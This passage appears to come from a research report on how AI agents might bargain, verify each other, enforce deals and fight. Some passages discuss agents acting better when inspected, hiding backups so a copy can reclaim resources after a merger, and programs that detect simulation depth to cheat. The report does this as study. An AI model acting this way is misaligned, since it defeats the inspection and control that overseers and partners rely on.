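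An agent can also prove a specific fact without allowing a full inspection. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the Americans devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Zero-knowledge proofs similarly show that a statement about data is true while revealing nothing else. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system in which one agent proves to another that a customer's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. Producing a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0. B might use the same method to prove that its reserves exceed some figure without showing where it keeps them.

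But an agent that chooses what to prove can also choose what to leave out. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, Artemov and Prud'homme (2026) study a game in which one player always picks the move whose worst possible outcome is best for it, while the other makes truthful, binding announcements about some of its own future moves. They prove that the announcing player needs very few announcements to bring about any outcome that such announcements could produce. If each player makes ten moves with two options each, the game can unfold in more than a million ways, but the announcing player needs at most ten announcements. A cautious agent could therefore lose by acting on a rival's disclosures even if all of them were true.

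### Checking that the copy is genuine

A reader asked Clifton and colleagues how an agent would know that the copy it had received was genuine. They replied that people can overstate the case for optimism when they overlook this problem, and that they knew of no paper on programs that read each other's code explaining how an agent could get good enough evidence. They had assumed that very capable AI systems might find solutions people cannot anticipate, but granted that such systems might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

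Gopalakrishna encounters a version of this problem even with simple numbers. A zero-knowledge proof works on whatever value an agent enters and cannot show that the value came from genuine records. Gopalakrishna suggests combining the proof with a certificate from sealed hardware confirming that a particular program read the value, but has tested this only with a mock certifying authority.

Proving that a particular AI model produced an answer is much harder. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), one system takes about 120 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. A faster method takes less than a second but proves only that an output resembles one from a replay. The checker has to trust that whoever ran the replay used the right model.

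Even if an agent showed its rival a perfect copy of itself, it could be running a different version on computers the rival did not know about. A copy might also behave better than the original if it detected that it was being inspected. DiGiovanni and Clifton take a related precaution. Their program hides from each simulated copy how deep in the simulation it is, since a program that could detect its depth could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real game.

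Participants in online discussions have suggested that, instead of using copies, the two agents could design a new agent together, watch each other build it, hand over all their resources to it and shut down. Neither would have to trust the other's code, because both would have seen what went into the new agent. Each would still have to check that the other had handed over everything.

The agents would also have to trust whoever sets up or runs the inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton say their box needs no mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the decisions, but the agents would still have to trust whoever built it. Coe and Vaynman consider neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying, but warn that a state may doubt the inspectors' impartiality or fear that its enemy will infiltrate them, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

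Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects these problems to make each other worse in any agreement to limit the training of advanced AI. Monitors would need records of how a country used its chips, but even summaries could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Better AI analysis would make cheating easier to detect, but it would also extract more secrets from the same data. Fearing this, the country would share less, and its rival, now less certain, would demand more. Daley suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected party can check what its rival collected and kept. Zero-knowledge methods can limit what a proof reveals, but Daley thinks they cannot settle how much risk is acceptable or who should judge unclear evidence.

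### Agents that cannot read themselves

An agent can disclose its plans only if it or its inspector can find them. Developers don't write a neural network's goals into it as readable instructions, and those goals may be spread across billions of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated in advance.

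Asking the agent may not help much either. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested language models in repeated games, a version of poker, and a game about a secret word. It compared what the models said they had inferred with what researchers could read from their internal activity, and found, in the words of its subtitle, "broken links between observations, beliefs, and actions." So an accurate account of such a model's beliefs might still be a poor guide to what it will do.

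Other researchers try to predict a network's behavior directly from its parameters. The Alignment Research Center has an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output over random inputs more efficiently than running the network many times. It has not yet extended the method to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. An agent inspecting a rival would also have a harder task, because it would want to know what the rival would do in a rare situation, such as when it could cheat and win.

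If agents sometimes cannot prove how strong they are, silence no longer reveals weakness. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) makes this point about company managers who may have no news to report. Suppose B has an even chance of being unable to prove its strength, however strong it is. A middling or strong B that can prove its strength does so, and A offers a silent B 37.5, the average chance of winning among silent Bs. A weak B stays silent, and because A cannot tell it from a B that lacks proof, it gets 7.5 more than its strength would earn. A strong B that cannot prove its strength expects 45 from fighting, so it refuses the offer. War therefore breaks out one time in six, even though a strong B would prove its strength if it could.

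### Settling by a simulated or miniature war

Agents that could not agree on who would win a war might settle the matter with a smaller contest. In the report's first example, a war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B after each side loses 10 in the fighting. If they instead fought at one hundredth of the scale, with the winner taking the whole stake, each might lose only 0.1. The small war would then be worth 59.9 to A and 39.9 to B, even if neither knew the odds beforehand.

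Keeping the war small would be difficult. When a stake of 100 depends on a minor battle, each side wants to send everything it has, so each would need a way to check the other's forces. The odds would also have to be the same in the small war as in a full one, which they would not be if one side's advantage lay in large reserves or a trick that works only once. If the battle served only to inform later bargaining, an agent with a secret weapon would do better to hold it back, as China did in 1950. The losing agent would also have to accept the result even though it could still fight a full war.

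A simulated war would waste less than a real one. If it ran on a sealed computer that revealed only the winner, neither side would learn the other's weak points. But the simulation would need accurate descriptions of both agents, so the problem of telling a genuine copy from a fake would remain.

### What indestructibility does to the price of openness

Suppose that war could destroy B, that B values its survival at 500, and that A offers 40 to an agent that proves nothing. A strong B would take the 40, because war would put its survival at risk. Proving its strength through an inspection would raise its share to 50, a gain of 10. But B would refuse the inspection if it added more than a 2 percent chance that A could destroy it, because 2 percent of 500 is 10, and any greater risk would outweigh the gain.

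If B is indestructible, it can lose only resources by allowing inspection. But it also gains less from proof, which now brings it only 5 more than the 45 it can expect from war. Indestructibility therefore reduces both B's possible loss from openness and its gain, and which falls more depends on what A could do with the information.

How long the loss would last also matters. Suppose the stake pays out every year, so a strong B gains 5 a year by proving its strength. If the inspection leads to a single raid in which B loses 8, B makes up the loss within two years and should let the inspectors in. If A instead uses what it learned to seize computers that bring in 8 a year, and B can never win them back, B is better off fighting. An agent that can quickly replace what it loses can therefore be more open than one whose losses are permanent.

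Agents with secure holdings have less to hide, but they may still want to conceal which unclaimed site they plan to take next, since a rival could get there first. Fully invulnerable agents can safely reveal everything, and they do not need to prove their strength because strength cannot win them anything from each other.

For some agents, openness could destroy the safety that let them risk being open. An agent may be indestructible only because its rival does not know where its backups are. To discourage the rival from attacking to find out whether the backups exist, the agent would have to prove that they do without revealing their location. It could switch off its main computers and let a copy answer from somewhere else, as long as the rival could not trace the reply. A zero-knowledge proof that the agent had recorded three backups would not be enough, because the proof could not show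 that the record was true.

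## Enforceable agreements and stakes that cannot be divided

Two agents that know everything about each other may still want something that only one of them can have. A lottery can settle such a dispute without destroying anything, and Powell proves that there is always a lottery both sides prefer to war.

Suppose A and B both want a site that they cannot split. War gives it to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and destroys a fraction d of its value. As a share of the site's original value, war is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both do better with the lottery if war destroys any of the value. For example, if the site is worth 100, the odds are 60 to 40 in A's favor, and war destroys a fifth of the value, then war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, while the lottery is worth 60 and 40.

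The argument covers fights of any length or complexity. Every fight over an indivisible thing gives A and B each some probability of getting it, after some average loss. Two sides with the same information agree on those figures, so they can design a lottery that has the same odds and avoids the loss. The lottery also suits agents that enjoy risk, whom Fearon had to exclude to guarantee a bargaining range, because it offers them the same gamble without the loss.

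Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. The parties to a contract dispute will accept an arbitrator if their chances are about the same as in court, because they save the cost of a trial. But arbitration is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

### When the loser attacks anyway

Wei Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AI systems may find it much easier than people do to act together. In the discussion that followed, Dai gave an example of what happens without enforcement. Suppose everyone knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each side a trillion dollars. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die in place of the war and save a trillion dollars each. If they can't, A attacks anyway when it loses the roll, and B's chance of ending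 up conquered is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

The roll has given A two chances instead of one. Dai also considers letting A take over B without a fight if A compensates B for its one-in-ten chance of winning. But once A controls B, A can take the compensation back.

With a stake of 100 and fighting costs of 10 each, either side would be tempted to fight after losing the draw, because the loser gets nothing and fighting is still worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Without enforcement, whichever side loses will fight, so the draw only delays the war. The loser would accept the result only if fighting cost it more than it could expect to win, which is 60 for A and 40 for B.

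The risk of destruction can make fighting worse than losing a lottery. In the earlier example where war destroyed the loser, fighting was worth −150 to A and −270 to B, so either agent would accept losing the lottery. If both become indestructible, the values of fighting return to 50 and 30, and whichever agent loses the lottery attacks. Indestructible agents therefore need enforcement more if they want to settle disputes by lottery.

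### What AI agents could not share

Most of what AI agents might dispute is easy to divide. Money and computing time come in small units, and both agents can have a copy of a program or a set of data. Copying doesn't help with something that is valuable only because nobody else has it, such as knowledge of an undisclosed flaw in widely used software.

Control of a single successor system is harder to share, as when there is only enough computing power to train one new agent and A and B each want it to pursue their own goal. Some stakes may also become indivisible because of how people argue over them. Powell cites the political scientist Stacie Goddard, who holds that territory comes to look indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim. Training an agent never to give up a certain asset would have a similar effect.

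If the whole stake goes to A, A can compensate B, and in the running example any payment between 30 and 50 leaves both better off than war. Secure holdings would remove Dai's objection, because A could not take back a payment that had already reached B. But B could accept the payment and then compete for the stake anyway, so the agents would still need a way to make both transfers at once.

They could also take turns. A might control a disputed system for three years and B for the next two. But control may make an agent stronger, and it may then refuse to give up the system when its turn ends. This is the problem of shifting power again, and it gives B a reason to fight before A's first turn begins.

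### Programs that read each other

AI agents might be able to bind themselves in a way that states cannot, by handing their decisions to programs that the other side can read. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004. Lin, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) how it makes cooperation possible in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

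The earlier surprise-attack example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides keep the deal, A gets 60 and B gets 40. A side that strikes alone gets 5 more than it would under the deal, and if both strike, each gets 10 less.

Now suppose that each side submits a program instead of choosing an action. The programs read each other and then act for their owners. Both sides submit a program with this rule:

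*If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep the deal. Otherwise, strike.*

Each program finds that the other's text matches its own, so both keep the deal. If A submits a program that strikes, the texts no longer match, and B's program strikes too. A then gets 50 instead of 60, and B would get 30 instead of 40 if it did the same. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the deal holds without a court or any future dealings between them. But two programs that always strike are also stable, so the method does not guarantee peace.

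The two programs must match exactly. If B's programmer renamed one variable, they would no longer match and would fight. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that any rewrite defeats this kind of cooperation, even one that leaves the program's behavior unchanged. Two agents from different developers would have to agree on every character of the code in advance.

Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program does. FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, keeps the deal only if it can prove that its opponent will keep it too. FairBot strikes against a program that always strikes, because it cannot prove that the program will keep the deal.

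When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, which looks circular. Let P be the claim that both will keep the deal. If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find it and keep the deal, so P would be true. It can therefore be proved from their code that P is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove that a claim is true if provable can also prove the claim itself. So a proof of P exists, both FairBots find it, and they keep the deal.

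This works even if the two programs express the same logic in different code. But according to Glass, researchers have achieved it only for agents written in a special-purpose logical language. Lin and colleagues note that no general method can work out how every possible program will behave, and an opponent could write its program to be as hard to analyze as possible.

A program could also simulate its opponent and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation contains another, and they never finish. The remedy is the one that DiGiovanni and Clifton used for disclosure: each program keeps the deal without looking in, say, 1 percent of cases. The chain of simulations then ends after about a hundred steps on average, and every program in the chain copies the peaceful move at its end. If A always struck instead, B's program would keep the deal 1 percent of the time and strike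 otherwise, so A would average

0.01 × 65 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.15,

far less than the 60 it gets by cooperating.

Early attempts to put these ideas into practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament, programs received each other's source code before playing, but Glass reports that the top three ignored it and played at random. The method also requires that the program each side reads is the one that will control the other side's forces, and each side can doubt this just as it can doubt that any other disclosure is genuine.

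### How well language models read strategies

An agent can learn little from another's billions of parameters, so Lin and colleagues propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use language models to interpret it. A language model can recognize that renaming a variable does not change what the code does, but it can also make mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how often a language model could predict a program's behavior from its code. They collected 239 programs that people had written to play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. A language model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6 percent of the time with the original code, and 84.2 percent after the researchers replaced nearly every name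 in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Accuracy at this level could be enough to deter cheating. Suppose B submits a program that strikes, and A's reader recognizes it 88 percent of the time and strikes back. B then averages

0.12 × 45 + 0.88 × 30 = 31.8,

which is less than the 40 it gets by keeping the deal. B would gain only if its trick worked more than two times in three. Mistakes would hurt honest agents too. If A misread an honest program 12 percent of the time and attacked, B would average 37 instead of 40, and some wars would start by accident. The bigger doubt is that the authors of the test programs were not trying to fool a reader, as an agent planning a betrayal would be.

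Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, using Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In each of ten stages, an agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which then played ten rounds. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some that they could deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types became more common, both honest cooperators and deceivers could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, where players collected coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximize their score replaced both.

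The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, agents mostly adapted by rewriting their programs between stages and responding to past moves. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated interaction, which two agents would not have if a single attack could decide their conflict.

### Mediators and contracts

An outside party can enforce a deal even if the agents cannot read each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such arrangements, mediators and contracts, with repeated play and reputation.

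A mediator publishes its plan in advance, and each agent can choose to let the mediator act for it. In the surprise-attack example, the mediator could promise to keep the deal if both agents delegate to it, and to strike on behalf of one agent if only that agent delegates. If A delegates and B does not, B gets 30 from the resulting war instead of the 40 it would get by delegating. The same reasoning applies to A, so both delegate.

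A contract can change the payoffs by making an agent that strikes pay the other a fine. Striking alone gains either agent 5, so any fine above 5 makes the deal stable. A fine above 15 makes keeping the deal the best choice whatever the other agent does, because the compensation for being attacked would exceed the loss from not striking back. The contract takes effect only if both agents accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players in the prisoner's dilemma do not reach cooperation if each can only promise payments on its own.

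Payments also have to be worth something to the agent that receives them. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a person who is emotionally attached to an object and could not pass on its full value by giving it away. An agent that cared only about its successor's goal might have no use for money unless it could spend the money on influencing that goal.

Tewolde and colleagues show that, in theory, mediators and contracts can each make an outcome stable if every player prefers it to an equilibrium of the original game. Repeated play can do the same if the players are likely enough to meet again, and reputation can if each player can also see how its partners' past partners behaved. But the worse outcome remains stable too, because no player gains by cooperating alone when everyone else refuses.

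The researchers collected more than 50,000 decisions from six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a plan and the group voted on which to use. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everybody does.

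| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-paid models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with longer chains of past behavior | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own past only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, all the models except the older GPT-4o refused to cooperate almost every time. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. In that simulation, cooperation became rarer when nothing enforced it and nearly universal under the three arrangements tested. Most of the models justified their choices at least partly by their own gain. These results support the view that selfish agents will use good enforcement, and that competition need not erode the cooperation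 that enforcement produces.

The gains from contracts were unequal. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. An agent that expected to do badly under a contract might refuse to sign it, and bargaining over its terms could fail like any other bargaining.

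The software in these experiments enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan, so the study shows that models can design and use enforcement, but not that anyone could provide it in a real conflict. An enforcer strong enough to punish two powerful AI agents could also exploit them. It would need less power if both agents handed over deposits beforehand, as in the escrow arrangement for governments described earlier. The enforcer would then only have to decide who gets the deposits, but the agents would still have to trust it with them.

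### Merging into a single agent

Dai's post suggests that AI agents could do without an enforcer by merging into one agent. Each could verifiably adopt the same compromise goal, or they could jointly build a successor with that goal and give it everything they own.

A simple compromise goal is a weighted sum of the two original goals, but it may not divide a stake in proportion to the weights. Suppose a successor tries to maximize 0.6 times A's share plus 0.4 times B's share of a stake of 100. Every unit it moves from B to A raises the total by 0.2, so it gives A everything. With equal weights, every division gives the same total. Fixed weights work better if each extra unit matters less to an agent than the one before. If each agent's utility is the logarithm of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lead to a 60 to 40 split.

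If the agents value every unit equally, they can choose the weights by lot, so that the successor serves only A's goal with probability 0.6 and only B's with probability 0.4. This is Powell's lottery, but merging solves the problem that made it fail, because the successor already owns everything when it learns the result and the losing side has nothing left to fight with. The same method would settle a dispute over whose goal a single successor should pursue.

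Weights that never change can also be wasteful when the two agents disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both. Critch proves that if no other policy would be better for both parties by their own estimates, the machine must judge each party's interests using that party's beliefs, and over time give more weight to whichever party better predicted what the machine observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and A thinks a new chip design has an 80 percent chance of working while B thinks it has a 20 percent chance. If the design works, the weights shift to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If it fails, they shift to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Both sides accept this rule in advance because each expects to benefit. The proof assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs, so it does not solve the problem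 of private information.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about robots' values than about whether robots obey the law. If robots used the same law among themselves as with people, people might keep their property and live comfortably. Dai replied that agents able to merge would not need law to keep peace among themselves. Dai also argued that an agent designed to let people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that was not.

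In the discussion of Dai's post, Hanson said the claim that AI would be vastly better at coordinating was implausible on its face. He had written elsewhere that even agents whose values match perfectly can coordinate poorly. Dai thought most real-world coordination costs came from differences in values, citing large companies, which lose a great deal to shirking, monitoring and internal rivalry. Another commenter doubted that a neural network would have a goal separate enough from the rest of it to combine with another network's goal. Dai expected agents with separable goals to win out over the others, partly because they could merge. Nobody has yet shown that agents like today's could merge.

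Indestructibility makes a merger harder to verify. An agent that keeps backups beyond its rival's reach can't easily prove that it has deleted them all. A forgotten or hidden copy could start running after the merger and try to take back what the agent gave away, though it would have no resources at first unless the agent had also held some back.

### Punishing an agent that cannot be removed

Governments can imprison people who break contracts, and a state that breaks a treaty may lose a war and disappear. Others can punish an indestructible cheater only in the weaker ways described earlier, such as seizing its property or refusing to deal with it, and by keeping any deposit it has handed over. If the cheater is fully invulnerable, refusing to deal with it is almost the only punishment left.

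Survival also helps enforce agreements, because a victim that survives can retaliate. Suppose the 100 in the surprise-attack example arrives anew every year, and neither side can disarm the other. If A strikes this year, it gains 5, but if B then strikes every year afterward, A gets 50 a year instead of 60. Keeping the deal is better for A as long as each year counts more than a third as much as the one before, and the same is true for B. A victim that had lost all its computers could not make this threat, so repeated play protects agents only if a surprise attack cannot cripple them.

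Glass's tournament shows what exclusion can achieve when a victim cannot strike back. In each round, one player held 60 units and either gave half to a second player or kept everything. The second player had no say, but the first could read the second's strategy, a short document in ordinary language, before deciding. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each of nine strategies required when paired with every strategy, including itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively.

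| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those who also share with takers | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.4 |

The selfish strategy came last because only the generous one shared with it, but that ranking depended on how Glass scored the game. Each player's score rose with the logarithm of what it received, so the first 30 of the 60 units were worth 3.43 points and the other 30 added only 0.68. Receiving one share therefore made up for giving away about five. If every unit had counted equally, the same decisions would have given the selfish strategy 570 units and Mirror 540. Excluding a cheater works only if cooperation creates value that the cheater would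 miss out on.

In the earlier example of a broken promise, A could gain 16 a year, after growing stronger, by taking back part of the 60 it had promised B. To discourage this, B and any other agents willing to join in would have to cut A off from trade or joint projects worth more than 16 a year to it for as long as A kept the gains.

Agents may also disagree about whom to exclude. The strategy Cooperation coalition refused to share with Generous for supporting takers, and Chivalry refused to share with Cooperation coalition for taking from Generous. Cooperation coalition took from Chivalry in return. Glass simulated 2,000 populations with different starting mixes of strategies, in which successful strategies became much more common. Strategies that punish generosity towards takers won in about 80 percent of the populations, and Chivalry and the strategies it protected won in the rest. Agents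 that all opposed cheating could therefore still come into conflict over how to enforce the rules, which is one form of the wider problem of incompatible commitments.

Agents also may not carry out their threats. If A strikes and B retaliates every year, B gets 30 a year instead of the 40 it could get by making peace. A may expect B to give in and offer the old deal again, in which case the threat does not deter A. Leventoğlu and Slantchev found this weakness in their model, where the prospect of an early peace made surprise attacks more tempting. A deposit avoids the problem because a victim that receives the cheater's deposit gains by enforcing the penalty. Programs that bind their owners also avoid it, unless the owners can agree to replace them.

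It may also be hard to identify the cheater. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that a person's body makes it hard to hide from the government, whereas a program that can copy itself anywhere might easily break agreements. An agent could move its resources to a new copy under another name and leave the old one to face the punishment. A deposit would still work, since the agent pays it before it can cheat, but a bad reputation would not follow the copy. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested might have rewarded this trick. In the reputation games, when a partner had just defected, the models refused to cooperate with it 80 to 100 percent of the time. They cooperated more with partners that had no history than with those that had cooperated in the previous round.

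## Costly fighting between fully informed agents that can only hurt each other

Threats of punishment can keep two agents fighting as well as hold them to a peaceful deal. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) models two states that know everything about each other and have nothing to gain by fighting. They may fight even though they could make peace at any time.

Slantchev's model is the formal model of war closest to the case of two indestructible agents. Neither side can eliminate or disarm the other, or take anything from it. An attack only does harm, to the attacker as well as the victim. Since neither side can fight to seize things, fighting in the model needs some other explanation.

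### Bargaining by turns

The model builds on a game from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players divide a pie worth 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, and so on without limit. Suppose a share of the pie loses 1% of its value with each round of delay. The first player then proposes to keep 0.5025, leaving 0.4975 for the other. The other accepts at once, because refusing would get it 0.5025 one round later, which is worth only 0.4975 now.

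No other outcome is possible if players make only threats they would want to carry out. As Busch and Wen (1995) explain in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, acceptance ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting. A player therefore accepts any offer at least as good as refusing, and the proposer never has to offer more than refusing is worth.

Slantchev adds a choice between war and peace after every refusal. Two states share a yearly flow of benefits, and each starts with a fixed share, the status quo. When one refuses a proposal, both decide whether to attack in that period, and then the refusing state makes the next proposal. Once they agree, the new shares last forever. Neither state wants to attack if the other does not, so peace can hold without enforcement.

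In the simplest equilibrium, both states propose the status quo and never attack. There are many other equilibria, because what happens after a refusal can now depend on who refused and on earlier events.

### The worst settlement for one side

Suppose A and B share a flow of 1 per period, and each gets 0.5 under the status quo. An agent that defends itself can secure 0.1 for that period whatever its opponent does. If both attack, each gets nothing. Each period again counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and all payoffs below are averages per period.

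Now suppose both agents expect that B will attack for one period if A refuses an offer, but that both will keep the peace for that period if B refuses one. Refusing therefore leaves A with 0.1 for a period and B with its usual 0.5.

Write a for A's share when A makes the proposal and a′ for its share when B does. A accepts B's proposal if it is at least as good as one period under attack followed by A's own proposal:

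a′ = (1 − δ) × 0.1 + δa.

B accepts A's proposal if it is at least as good as one period of peace followed by B's own proposal:

1 − a = (1 − δ) × 0.5 + δ(1 − a′).

Solving the two equations gives

a = (0.5 + 0.1δ)/(1 + δ),

which is 0.301 when δ is 0.99. For very patient agents it approaches 0.3, halfway between what A has in peace and what it can secure under attack.

The threat behind this settlement is credible even though attacking hurts B. If B failed to attack when it should, both agents would go back to expecting the status quo, and B would get 0.5. If B attacks, it gets 0.699 from the next period on, so it would average 0.692 even if the attack left it with nothing for one period.

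With the roles reversed, the same reasoning gives B 0.301 and A 0.699. Any division between these extremes can be an equilibrium. A's ability to withstand attack determines its worst settlement, and its ability to hurt B determines its best. If A could secure 0.3 under attack instead of 0.1, its worst settlement would rise to about 0.4. If A's attacks could push B down only to 0.3, A's best settlement would fall to about 0.6. Slantchev argues that earlier theories included only the costs a state bears and left out its ability to impose costs on its opponent.

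### Fifty periods of fighting

These lopsided settlements make a war possible. Suppose both agents expect to fight for 50 periods, demanding everything and refusing every offer, and then to divide the flow equally. If either departs from this plan, by making a reasonable offer or by not attacking, both switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that agent.

At the start, A compares two payoffs. Fighting on gives it nothing for 50 periods and 0.5 afterwards, which is worth

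0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.3025.

Stopping gives A 0.301, so it fights, and B reasons the same way. If the war lasted 51 periods, fighting would be worth 0.2995, so A would rather take the bad settlement at once. The temptation to stop is strongest at the beginning. Halfway through, with 25 periods left, fighting on is worth 0.389.

Both agents could have had 0.5 from the first day, so each loses almost 40 percent of that by fighting. They learn nothing from the war because both were fully informed from the start. Neither can end it by offering the equal split that both know is coming. If A offers it on the first day, B sees this as a departure from the plan and expects A to accept much less one period later. Refusing is then worth 0.699 to B and accepting only 0.5, so B refuses.

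A war that ends in an unequal division has to be shorter. If A will get 0.6 and B 0.4, they can fight for at most 28 periods, because B has less to wait for.

Faster bargaining does not prevent long fights. Slantchev points out that shorter periods allow more frequent offers but also reduce the harm done in each period of fighting. If each year counts 95 percent as much as the year before, agents with the payoffs in the example could exchange offers every second and still fight for almost ten years. At 99 percent, they could fight for about 51 years. The Coase conjecture, by which rapid offers shorten wars over unknown costs, does not rule out these long fights.

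The calculation assumes the two agents are equally patient. *On The Power to Hurt* (Houba and Wen, 2006) gives a counterexample to one of Slantchev's formulas for sides with unequal patience, in which one state does even worse than the formula allows. *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model* (Houba and Wen, 2007) confirms the formula for equally patient sides and shows that no simple formula exists in general. Unequal patience can therefore widen the range of settlements, which makes more fighting possible.

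Some ways of hurting an opponent don't lead to this result. In one of Busch and Wen's examples, the players face a prisoner's dilemma after each refusal. Each gets 0.4 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.9 and its victim loses 1.1. To improve B's position after a refusal, A would have to cooperate when it would rather defect, and B would have to compensate A in its next offer. If B defects, it gains 0.9 but owes A the 1.1 that A lost. If B cooperates, it gains 0.4 but owes A the 0.5 that A gave up by not defecting. Either way B owes more than it gains, so both players defect after every refusal, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement. If the lone defector instead gets 0.6 and its victim loses only 0.2, B can compensate A and still gain, and many equilibria appear. In Slantchev's model, peace after B's refusals needs no compensation because neither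 side wants to break it, which is part of why the punishments work.

### Strikes between a union and a firm

Economists had already found the same effect in wage bargaining. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, show that a union may strike for several periods before it settles, even though the union and the firm are both rational and fully informed. They suggest that the result also applies to tariff wars, debt negotiations and war in general.

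*Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) explains the model in plain terms. The union and the firm take turns proposing a wage. After each refusal, the union either strikes, in which case neither side earns anything, or keeps working at the old wage. The union gets its best deal by striking whenever the firm turns down its offer and working whenever it turns down the firm's.

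Suppose the firm brings in 100 a week to split with its workers, the old wage bill is 40, and each week counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The union can always get 40 by continuing to work. By the reasoning used for A and B, the firm's worst settlement gives it 60/1.99, or about 30, so a settlement can give the workers anything from 40 to about 70. Neither side would go through a strike that left it with less than its worst settlement, so together they must end up with at least 70 of the 100. The longest possible strike is therefore 35 weeks, followed by a wage bill of about 57.

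If the old wage bill were 20, the strike could last 50 weeks. This fits Fernandez and Glazer's conclusion, quoted by Chun and colleagues, that a lower old wage and a more profitable firm allow longer strikes. In Fernandez and Glazer's model, only the union can impose costs. Slantchev extended it to let both sides impose them.

### What invulnerability changes

How much fighting can occur depends on how far each agent can push the other below the status quo. In the table, the status quo stays at 0.5 each while the amount an agent can secure under attack rises.

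| What each agent can secure under attack | Settlements A could end up with | Longest war before an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.301 to 0.699 | 50 periods |
| 0.3 | 0.401 to 0.599 | 22 periods |
| 0.45 | 0.475 to 0.525 | 5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | None |

The last row is full invulnerability, and a simpler argument gives the same result. If A can have 0.5 in every period whatever B does, it will never accept an outcome worth less, and the same is true for B. Together they must get at least 1, which is the full amount available, so no equilibrium can waste anything. Full invulnerability therefore removes this cause of conflict completely, without any promises or inspections.

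Two agents with secure holdings might fall in the third row if each can still do outside damage worth 0.05 a period to the other. A short war between them would then remain possible.

Both agents have to be invulnerable. If only A is, A will never take less than 0.5, but B can still end up with as little as 0.301. Together they are guaranteed only about 0.8, so a war could waste up to a fifth of the flow. A could also get as much as 0.699 without fighting by threatening to attack.

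### Losing the power to hurt

Slantchev concludes that states often stop fighting because they can no longer hurt the enemy, even if the enemy has not conquered them. In the example, if A can no longer damage B, the best settlement A can hope for falls from 0.699 to 0.5.

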